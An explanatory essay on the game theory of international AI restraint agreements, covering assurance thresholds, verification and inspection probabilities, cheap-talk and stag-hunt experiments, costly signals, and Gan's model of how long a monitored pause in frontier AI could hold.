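Inspections can raise a government's confidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Suppose government A starts with even odds that B is holding back. Inspectors then visit B. They never accuse a restrained government falsely, and if B is racing they find out in time with detection probability d. In 100 such cases, B is holding back in 50, and all 50 produce a clean report. B is racing in the other 50, and 50(1 − d) of those produce a clean report too. After a clean report, the probability that B is holding back is therefore

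50 / (50 + 50(1 − d)) = 1/(2 − d).

When c is 3, A needs at least 2/3 of clean reports to be true. A detection probability of 50% is enough, because inspectors then miss 25 of the 50 racers, and 50 of the 75 clean reports are true. When c is 2.2, A needs 91% of clean reports to be true, so inspectors must catch 90% of racers. They then miss 5, and 50 of the 55 clean reports are true.

The answer also depends on how much A trusted B initially. The table gives the detection probability a single inspection needs, again with g = 2 and no false alarms.

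| Shared cost c | Assurance threshold | Starting belief 20% | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 91% | 97.5% | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 87.5% | 50% | No inspection needed |
| 5 | 40% | 62.5% | No inspection needed | No inspection needed |

A suspicious government needs much better inspections than a trusting one with the same payoffs. Repeating inspections can help. Four inspections that each catch half of all racers would together catch 94%, which is enough even with c at 2.2 and 50-50 odds. But this holds only if the inspections fail independently. If a secret data centre is missing from the inspectors' list, they will miss it on all four visits.

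False alarms can end an agreement that both governments want to keep. If each side inspects the other, and inspectors wrongly accuse a restrained government 10% of the time, there is a 19% chance of at least one false accusation. A willing government that believes the accusation will race, and its rival will then race in response.

Reassuring a willing rival can take more verification than deterring an unwilling one, though people often assume it takes less. Suppose a willing government prefers joint restraint to racing alone by only 1, but would lose 100 by being left behind. It must be 99% sure that the other side will hold back, and if it starts from even odds, it needs inspectors who would catch 99% of racers. An unwilling government that would gain 1 by cheating can be deterred by a 20% chance of a penalty of 10, provided that somebody would impose it. A heavier penalty can make up for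 weak detection, but it does nothing for a government that fears discovering the other side's cheating too late. Parties to a treaty with penalties can have the same fear if they doubt that the penalties restrain everyone else.

### Could verification be "far from perfect"?

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, arguing that verification of an agreement not to build superintelligence "could be far from perfect" because the dangers of a race make joint restraint so much better than a joint race. With their illustrative payoffs of 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S, the threshold is 1/(8 + 1), or 1/9, so a government could still hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

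However, their table gives the payoffs as "2,0" when the row player cooperates and the column player defects. By the usual convention the row player's payoff comes first, so the player who holds back alone would get 2 and the lone racer 0. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a harmony game. The payoffs fit a trust dilemma only if the column player's comes first. The order is probably a slip, since the text describes the trust dilemma correctly.

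A threshold of 1/9 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Katzke and Futerman reason that the critical probability falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race (R − P) widens. That is true in the RAND model if g stays the same, because R − P there is c. In general, though, the threshold also depends on T and S. If R is 10 and P is 1 as before, but T is 9 and S is −8, the gap is still 9 and the threshold is 90%. Their assumptions lower S, because they suppose a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, equal to losing control of a superintelligence.

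Their example of American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control implies a much higher threshold than their table does. Because those leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they should hold back only if they are at least 90% sure that China won't build. The threshold in this example is one minus the risk of losing control, so it would fall to 50% only if that risk were 50%.

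Imperfect verification might be enough even with a threshold of 90%. The leaders in the example start out 80% confident, because they think China has a 20% chance of building. If an inspection that would catch a Chinese project 56% of the time found nothing, their confidence would rise to 90%. If they started out only 50% confident, the inspection would have to catch 89% of such projects to raise their confidence to 90%. The claim that verification could be far from perfect therefore depends heavily on the leaders' initial trust, as well as on how dangerous a race would be.

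### Why wanting the same outcome is not enough

Katzke and Futerman also suggest that verification might play only a partial role. If both states were rational and each knew the other was, each would see that the other had no reason to defect. But a rational, willing state has a reason to race if it doubts its rival, and its rival may doubt it too.

Suppose government A will hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that B will too, and it is 80% sure that B is willing. A willing B will still race if it doubts A. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that a willing B trusts it enough to hold back, A puts the probability of B's restraint at only 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. A therefore races, even though both governments may have been willing to hold back. Each has to judge the other's beliefs as well as its wishes, and inspecting chips reveals those beliefs only indirectly.

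Game theorists use risk dominance to judge which equilibrium is more robust to this kind of doubt. In a symmetric two-player game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. Joint restraint is risk-dominant when the assurance threshold is below 1/2, and a joint race is risk-dominant when the threshold is above 1/2. In the RAND example, joint restraint is risk-dominant only when c is above 4, twice the gain from haste. When c is between 2 and 4, both governments prefer joint restraint, but a joint race is risk-dominant.

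van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave a striking reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. In their model, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player sees those payoffs with a small error. The players then rule out any choice that no rational player would make, then any choice that makes no sense once those are gone, and so on. As the errors shrink towards zero, only the risk-dominant choice survives in games with two players and two actions.

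In the RAND payoffs, suppose g is 2 and each government has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of c. A government whose estimate is below 2 races whatever it expects its rival to do. A government whose estimate is 2.05 would hold back only if it were about 98% sure that its rival would too. It can't be that sure, because the rival's estimate may well be below 2, so it races. A government whose estimate is 2.1 must then allow for a rival that would race at 2.05, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates up to 4. At 4, a government needs only 50% confidence, and its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. Two governments that both estimate c at about 3 would therefore race, even though each is nearly right about the danger and would prefer that neither raced.

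Real governments are unlikely to reason through that many steps, but the argument does identify a problem that better intelligence alone would not fix. The chain starts with each government's uncertainty about what the other has concluded, so making their private estimates more accurate doesn't help. A public assessment could break the chain if both governments accept it and each knows that the other does. Abraham and colleagues similarly expect the incentive to accelerate to persist until countries have ways to coordinate based on "a common knowledge of the global risks".

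In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to any number of players and actions, in games where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. They found that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one survives can depend on fine details of the errors. A simple cutoff at 50% might therefore not apply to ten AI developers.

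### Can a promise supply the missing confidence?

Promises of restraint may not reassure two willing governments, because a government that means to race also has a reason to make them. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1990) argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* that such promises therefore convey no information. In his example, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, so the threshold is 7/8, and even a player that races gains 1 if the other holds back.

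The argument requires T to be greater than P, as it always is in the RAND model, where the difference is g. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had originally given priority to the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, but Harsanyi later wrote that Aumann had persuaded him to rely on risk dominance alone. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin saw the force of the argument but suspected that talk would still lead the hunters to choose the stag. Farrell found Aumann's logic compelling if a player chooses a move and then a message, but less clear if the message comes first.

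Several experiments have since tested the question on people playing for money. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had players choose between a safe action that always paid 800 and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky action therefore paid more on average only if the chance that the other player would choose it was above 80%. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair reached the better outcome without messages. When one player could announce an intention, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 90% did. But because the safe action paid 800 whatever the other player did, a player who planned to choose it had no reason to lie about it.

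Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements to cooperate are less reliable when every player has a motive to promise cooperation. At the University of Manchester, 160 people played ten rounds each, with a new partner every round. Some played Cooper and colleagues' game. Others played a version in which the safe action paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, so even a player who planned to play safe gained by promising to cooperate. Pairs who agreed on the better outcome achieved it 93% of the time in the original game and 25% of the time in the altered one. Talk even increased the share of rounds in which one player took the risk alone, from 27% to 47%. In an AI agreement, that would mean one government holding back while the other raced.

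Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found almost the opposite with 252 participants in Barcelona. The payoffs gave players the motive to mislead that Aumann described, and thresholds ranged from 67% to 88%. When one player in each pair sent a written statement of intent before choosing an action, 86% of pairs reached the better outcome, compared with 16% without messages. When the sender chose an action before writing the message, only 38% did, as Farrell's comment had suggested.

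| Experiment | Who sent messages | Motive to mislead? | Better outcome without messages | Better outcome with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player, before acting | Yes | 16% | 86% |
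| Charness | One player, after acting | Yes | 13% | 38% |

Nobody has fully explained the difference between Manchester and Barcelona. When Charness repeated Clark and colleagues' altered game with one-way written messages, 84% of pairs succeeded, so the payoffs were not the cause. He suggested that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that handwriting may be more credible than a computer signal, or that the two groups expected different things of each other. Whichever explanation is right, Aumann's claim that a promise conveys no information looks too strong, since talk improved results in both places, though the size of the improvement is very hard to predict.

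Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but they kept only about one in ten of those promises, and 2% of pairs cooperated. Talk can help willing parties but does little to restrain unwilling ones, so a government that doesn't know which kind it faces can't assume the Barcelona success rate. The effect of order is also a problem for AI diplomacy, because a government that declares its restraint after its laboratories have started a large project is in the position of the sender who acted first.

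*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared, in three games, letting players talk with showing them what their partners had done in the past, and found that both made successful coordination more likely. Inspections are more like showing past behaviour, although an actor that has held back so far may not continue to do so.

### What the threshold predicts

Experiments without communication test more directly whether the threshold matters. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight stag-hunt experiments with 970 participants and ran a new one. They measured the basin of attraction of stag, which is the largest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still the best choice. This equals one minus the assurance threshold, so a larger basin means a lower threshold. People chose stag more often when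 the basin was larger, and the relationship grew stronger with experience.

Risk dominance did not fully determine people's choices, though, so a high threshold makes failure more likely but not inevitable. In the two pooled treatments with a threshold below 50%, most people chose stag by the eighth round. With thresholds between 50% and 90%, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 90% across treatments and reached 100% in some sessions.

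In *Coordination in stag hunt games*, Silva (2024) used ten experiments covering 33 games and 2,528 choices to argue that the size of the reward also matters. In two games with the same threshold of 54%, 50% of players chose stag by round 75 in one and 88% in the other, which had a larger difference between its two equilibria. This gives some support to Katzke and Futerman's intuition about the gap between joint restraint and a joint race. A large gap may draw people towards the better outcome even when it leaves the threshold unchanged. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, likewise found that higher payoffs and lower risk each had a separate effect. But Silva also found that stag needs a bigger advantage than hare does to become established.

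Students playing for small sums are a poor model of governments, which can negotiate for months and have far more to lose. The players also knew their payoffs exactly, whereas governments have to guess their own and each other's. That makes the experiments more useful for showing which conditions help than for predicting how often an AI agreement would succeed.

One of those conditions is the number of players. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a many-player stag hunt in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. According to Charness's summary, small groups with fixed membership converged on the best outcome, while large groups failed to coordinate.

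Assurance is harder to get when there are more rivals. Suppose a company will hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that all its rivals will too, and that the rivals decide independently. If it has one rival, that rival must be at least 67% likely to hold back. With four rivals, each must be about 90% likely, and with nine, about 96%. The requirement is less strict if the company can tolerate a few rivals that don't hold back, or if a single rule binds all the companies, because their decisions are then no longer independent.

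## How can an actor show that it is willing to hold back?

An actor can show that it is willing to hold back by sending a costly signal, which is an act with drawbacks that a willing actor would accept but an unwilling one would avoid. Governments need costly signals because they usually can't tell whether a rival has the preferences of the stag hunt or of the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone is weak evidence. Good behaviour can be weak evidence too, since a government that intends to race may hold back for a year to gain its rival's trust for later, when more is at stake.

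### Threatening the fearful and reassuring the predatory

Government A can misjudge government B in two ways. If B is willing to hold back but afraid of A, threats and a bigger AI programme from A give B a good reason to race. If B is unwilling and A slows down alone to reassure it, A lets B take the lead. Refusing to sell China advanced chips, for instance, is a sensible precaution if China would race regardless, but may be a damaging provocation if China would otherwise have held back.

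In a security dilemma, each state makes itself safer in ways that leave the others less safe, so they respond in kind. The mistake behind it is threatening a fearful rival. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in a 1978 article. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, credit him with showing how the likelihood of conflict depends on the balance between attack and defence and on what each side believes about the other's intentions.

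A can misjudge B's preferences and still see behaviour that seems to confirm its judgement. If B is willing to hold back but races out of fear after A threatens it, B behaves just as an unwilling government would, so the threat seems justified. If B is unwilling but accepts A's reassurance and waits for a better time to race, it looks like a good partner until then. A therefore can't learn B's preferences from B's response to a policy unless willing and unwilling governments would respond differently.

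### Kydd's two rounds

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked when states can find such a policy, and he developed the answer further in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, adapted his model for people to play in a laboratory. Two governments play the same game twice. Each knows whether it is willing, with stag-hunt payoffs, or unwilling, with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, but knows only the probability that the other is willing. Kydd calls this probability trust. Both choose at the same time, and each sees what the other did before the second round starts.

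The first-round payoffs equal the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, which measures the first-round stakes. In AI, the first round might be a three-month halt to one kind of training run, and the second a lasting cap on compute. If α is 0.5, the halt has half the stakes of the cap.

Suppose trust is 1/3 on both sides. As in the earlier tables, a willing government gets 4 from joint restraint and 3 from racing alone, while an unwilling one gets 3 from joint restraint and 4 from racing alone. Either type gets 2 from a joint race and 1 from holding back alone. Suppose also that a willing government will hold back in the second round only if both sides held back in the first.

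Both kinds of government then gain equally from a good first impression. If the rival is willing to hold back, a government that has earned its trust gets 4 in the second round instead of 2. A willing government gets 4 because both hold back, and an unwilling one gets 4 because it races while its rival holds back. The rival has a one-in-three chance of being willing, so the expected gain is 2/3.

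But the two kinds pay different prices for that impression. An unwilling government loses 1 by holding back in the first round, whatever its rival does. A willing government loses 1 if its rival races but gains 1 if its rival holds back, so with trust at 1/3 its expected loss is only 1/3. Both losses are multiplied by α. The unwilling government therefore won't bother to pretend if α is above 2/3, and the willing one will take the risk if α is below 2. Between those limits, holding back reveals a willing government. For any trust t below one half, the limits are

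2t < α < 2t/(1 − 2t).

Outside this range, willing and unwilling governments may act alike. The model has four main kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Prior trust | First-round stakes | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | Low | Intermediate | Only the willing hold back | Willing pairs hold back |
| Competitive pooling | Low | High | Everyone races | Everyone races |
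| Mixed | Low | Low | The willing hold back, and the unwilling sometimes do | The willing sometimes hold back |
| Cooperative pooling | High | Low | Everyone holds back | Only the willing hold back |

If the stakes of the first round are too high, even willing governments are afraid to go first. If they are too low, an unwilling government gives up little by pretending to be willing, so others learn little or nothing from its restraint. This outcome, called cooperative pooling, may look like success after the first round, but it leaves willing governments open to exploitation in the second. With trust at 2/3, an unwilling government would be exposed only if the first round were more important than the second, which defeats the purpose of starting small.

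The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone races in both rounds, whatever the stakes. Kydd sets it aside because governments that trust each other enough would not settle for it. That assumption is optimistic, because players in stag-hunt experiments often settle for the worse outcome.

### Is there always a first step of the right size?

Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. They argue that reassurance has a "Goldilocks problem". When states are insecure, a convincing gesture is too dangerous even for a state that is willing to hold back. When exploitation is difficult, a hostile state can safely make the same gesture and wait for a better opportunity. Offensive realists doubt that conditions often fall between these extremes.

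Kydd argues in his 2005 book, as quoted by Yoder and Haynes, that willing states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Being exploited hurts willing and hostile states equally, but only a hostile state gives up something it wants by not exploiting its rival. Deeper mistrust therefore calls for a smaller first step.

Kydd is right in the example above, but the range of suitable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. With trust at 20%, the first round must matter 40% to 67% as much as the second. With trust at 10%, the range is 20% to 25%, and at 1% it is 2% to about 2.04%. No negotiator could measure the stakes of an AI agreement that precisely.

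The range of first steps that separate the two kinds of government can also disappear. In the example, an unwilling government values deceiving a trusting rival at 4, as much as a willing one values joint restraint. If the unwilling government instead valued racing alone at 6 in both rounds, it would have more reason to earn trust in order to betray it, and no first step would separate the two kinds if trust were below 1/6. Kydd's 2000 article gives the general condition that trustworthy actors must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition may not hold for AI if an unwilling government expects racing alone to bring it lasting dominance.

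### A test in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. They paired players at random for each game and told them their own payoffs and the chance that their partner was willing, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. Between rounds, players earned 50 cents for correctly guessing which kind of partner they had.

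The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Both kinds of player held back less often as the stakes rose, but unwilling players stopped doing so at lower stakes than willing ones. Willing players' share of the cooperative first moves therefore rose from under 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of willing players reached joint restraint in the second round most often at intermediate stakes, where cooperative moves were both fairly common and fairly good evidence of willingness.

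However, the effect was much weaker in the experiment than in the model. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and in the model, every willing pair holds back in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. In the experiment, the success rate across all levels of trust peaked at just over 40%, at the most favourable level of stakes. With high trust, it peaked at 54%. With low trust, 60% to 80% of willing pairs failed even at intermediate stakes.

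Excessive caution was part of the reason. Where it made sense for willing players to hold back in the first round, they raced 43.4% of the time. Racing could reduce their earnings. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, holding back earned 91 cents on average and racing earned 65. Those who raced also judged their partners correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for those who held back. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to uncertainty. This gives some support to the offensive realists' view of how people behave, even if their logic fails.

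Officials may reason more carefully than students, but the students had an easier problem than governments do, as in the stag-hunt experiments. Here they even knew the exact odds that their partner was willing to hold back.

### How mistrust persists

A single misreading can lead to lasting mistrust even between two governments that are willing to hold back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model a repeated game in which the sides take turns moving first, and the second mover sometimes mistakes restraint for aggression. Each government cares only about its payoff in the current round, so none holds back just to make a good impression.

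Suppose two governments, A and B, each start with a 20% suspicion that the other is unwilling to hold back, and 5% of restrained acts look like racing. With stag-hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a government moving first holds back only if its suspicion is below about 65%. If B misreads A's restraint, its suspicion jumps to 83%, so it races when its turn comes to move first. A sees what looks like racing but can't tell whether B is unwilling, B misread A, or A is misreading B. A's suspicion rises to 72%, so it races too. They then race forever, because neither sees anything that would change its mind.

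If A can see that B has misread it, however, A understands why B is racing and keeps holding back, which gives B more chances to see its restraint correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two willing governments in this situation eventually settle on joint restraint. This is a reason for an AI agreement to share inspectors' findings with the inspected government as well as its rival, so that the inspected government learns when an innocent activity has caused alarm.

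Outside the model, governments often disagree about what an act meant. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a serious escalation. A frontier training run that one government considers routine could easily cause a similar disagreement.

Mistrust can also come and go. If governments remember only the latest act, they eventually realise that their quarrel could have started by accident, and they try restraint again. With the numbers above, they would try every third round. If only 1% of restrained acts looked like racing, they would wait 14 rounds, because rarer errors make apparent racing stronger evidence of bad intentions. Better intelligence therefore makes accidental races less frequent but longer. The model leaves out the opposite error, mistaking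 racing for restraint, which a government might make if its rival had a secret data centre.

### Which acts would count in AI?

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for costly signals in AI. It uses four categories from Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which differ in when an actor incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how well each would work for the United States if it wanted to convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The last column of the table gives that paper's assessment.

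| Signal | When the actor pays | CSET's example in AI | Could an aggressive state imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Yes, unless breaking its word costs more than it gains |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Investment in testing facilities | Yes |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for AI chips in data centres | Yes |
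| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost through later conduct | Investment in more interpretable models | Less easily, if the recoverable amount is large enough |

Patell and Guest are sceptical of sunk and installment costs because an aggressive state has at least as much reason to incur them as a restrained one. Both want to avoid a preventive attack, and the aggressive state also wants the chance to dominate later. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. For example, a state could place assets in escrow, which it would recover if it kept its commitment and forfeit if it broke it. But a deposit large enough to restrain an unwilling state works more as a penalty than as a signal.

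Patell and Guest also identify two problems with judging a future superpower by its present conduct. A sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial to a state that has gained enormous power through AI, and the state's leaders may be replaced or change their minds. Companies change too. For example, Anthropic amended a core safety pledge as competition grew, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. However, Patell and Guest note that adversaries are unlikely to be certain that the United States could dominate them or would want to, so even an imperfect signal might reassure them enough to prevent an attack. An imperfect signal might also be enough for an agreement to hold back, because it only has to raise a willing rival's confidence above its assurance threshold.

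Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors can be a strong signal, because an unwilling government would have to stop racing there, a loss that a willing one doesn't suffer. The signal is much weaker if the government could train its best models at another site. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of compute across the country. Even a willing government might worry that inspectors would learn technical secrets. Allowing a visit to one minor site would be safe, but an unwilling government could easily do the same. Opening every site might be more than a fearful government would risk. The size of the first step therefore matters here, as it does in Kydd's model.

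Delaying a release is easier to imitate, because a developer can keep a model from the public while still using it internally and training its successor. The delay can cost a lot of revenue, but it need not slow the race for capability, and it may even help the developer by preventing rivals from training on the model's answers. CSET's study praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot Claude, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Dario Amodei has since said that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Giving up that much is some evidence that Anthropic is cautious about releasing models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would stop developing them if its rivals did.

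A delay reveals even less when a government asks for it. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default. A company willing to hold back and an unwilling one would probably both have complied, so a rival could learn little about OpenAI's preferences from the delay.

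Publishing damaging test results is harder to judge, because some results damage a developer less than they appear to. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided against a broad release because of the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities and offered access to selected partners instead, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Sam Altman, who runs a competitor, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", Axios reported. He had his own reasons to say so, but evidence of dangerous capabilities also shows that a model is capable, so a developer unwilling to hold back might be happy to publish it.

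Results showing that a developer can't control its model would be less useful as advertising. But publishing them might lose a developer the same customers whether or not it was willing to hold back, so outsiders might still be unable to tell which kind of developer it was. Publication would be better evidence of willingness if it triggered a halt that the developer couldn't easily reverse, because an unwilling developer would then lose its chance to race. Outsiders would also need some assurance that the developer wasn't hiding worse results. Even if they can't infer the developer's motives from what it publishes, the results may make its rivals more wary of rushing.

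### Agreements made in a hurry

Building trust through a small first step takes time, and leaders may wait until they have time for only a single high-stakes agreement. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between 2020 and 2024. Players acted as the American and Chinese governments and AI companies approaching radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

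Negotiations often started near the end of the game and usually failed to satisfy both states. When players reached a hasty agreement, defections often led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Usually at least one cheated, even though the facilitator told players how hard cheating would be, based on the effort they had put into verification. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

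These games are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Three facilitators drew the lessons from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also rewarded players for winning, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it implicitly zero-sum, so some of the cheating may reflect the rules more than what real governments would want. A team deciding whether to cheat on the last turn also had no future relationship to protect. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and then agreed on rigorous verification.

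## How much monitoring deters an actor that would rather race?

Monitoring deters an actor that would rather race if the expected loss from getting caught outweighs the gain from cheating. The required probability of detection can be well below 100%. It is 50% in the RAND example and 32% in a more detailed model of a pause. Both figures assume that the other side would respond to a violation and that its response would work.

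### Turning one problem into the other

With the shared cost of haste at 1, the RAND payoffs are 6 for R, 7 for T, 5 for P and 3 for S, so each country would rather race alone than share in restraint. Suppose the two countries agree to hold back and monitor each other. A country that cheats undetected gets T. If its rival finds out in time, the rival starts racing too, and the cheat gets P. With a detection probability of d, cheating pays on average

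(1 − d)T + dP = 7 − 2d.

Holding back pays 6, so cheating stops being profitable once d reaches 50%. In general, the detection probability has to be at least

(T − R)/(T − P).

A cheat who is caught loses only the agreement, with no court or fine involved. A further penalty worth 2 would lower the required detection probability to 25%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) finds the same trade-off in arms control, where a state will comply if the detection probability exceeds its gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and its loss if caught. Without the further penalty, the gain and the loss are both 1, which again gives 50%.

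Monitoring also protects the country that holds back, which gets P instead of S if it discovers the cheating in time. It therefore lowers T and raises S, while R stays at 6 and P at 5:

| Detection probability | Average payoff from racing alone | Average payoff from holding back alone | Assurance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 3 | None: racing is dominant |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
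| 90% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 20% |

At 75% the game is a stag hunt, so an assurance problem remains even when enforcement succeeds. The threat of ending the agreement restrains a country only while that country expects the agreement to survive.

In the RAND model, monitoring effectively reduces the gain from haste from g to (1 − d)g, so the assurance threshold falls from g/c to (1 − d)g/c. At a detection probability of exactly 50%, a country no longer benefits from cheating, but it would hold back only if it were certain that the other would too. If negotiators aimed for the minimum monitoring that removes the benefit of cheating, any doubt about the other country could undo the agreement.

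Deterrence depends on the chance of detection that a potential cheat expects. If a country's intelligence services would catch 75% of violations but its rival thinks they would catch only 40%, the rival will cheat. Governments usually like to keep their detection abilities secret, which may help them catch a cheat but does little to deter one.

### Gan's model of a pause

Discovering a violation too late is not much use. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) added a "critical time" to the mathematics of inspections. This is the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar idea, the response window, to work out how long two rivals could sustain a pause in frontier AI.

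Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. During the pause, both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the outcome is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them races alone and takes all of it. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Together with assumed chances of catastrophe, these values give the four payoffs:

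| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint (R) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Racing alone (T) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Joint race (P) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Holding back alone (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

T is above R, so the countries have an enforcement problem. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower can accept or refuse. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to keep the pause or secretly break it. When one country cheats, proof emerges at random, m times a month on average. If it emerges within the response window of w months, the other country can start racing again, which gives both countries P, or stay paused, which leaves it with S. Later proof makes no difference. The chance of finding proof in time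 is 1 − e^(−mw).

The pause holds only if the threat to restart is believable. A country that has just caught its rival cheating must do better by racing than by waiting, so P must be greater than S. In this example, P is 1.0 and S is 0.6.

The monitoring must also be good enough to deter cheating. An actor gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so the probability of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond if it can restart at once. A rate of 0.032 findings per month is enough to reach the 32% threshold in that time. This is a lax requirement, since proof would take 31 months on average to emerge.

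Finally, each country must prefer paying for the monitoring to having no agreement. Gan sets the price at 27 for each unit of m. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more than a joint race, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings per month. The required 0.032 costs 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

A 32% detection probability removes the profit from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. That matters if the other side has misjudged that country's payoffs. Deterring a country that valued control at 6 instead of 4 would take a detection probability of about 44%, so monitoring designed for the country in the example would not be enough. Limiting a cheat's chance of success to 10% would cost each party about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. The most monitoring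 the parties would pay for gives them only a 49% chance of catching a cheat within the first 12 months.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower is only six months behind, but the response window starts at 12 months because 81% of the follower's progress at the start of the pause comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. A cheating follower benefits less from this knowledge as it closes the gap, and has to do the last part of the work itself.

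During the pause, however, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats a year into the pause starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but with much more compute, so it catches up faster. The shorter window requires more frequent findings, and these cost more:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
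|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

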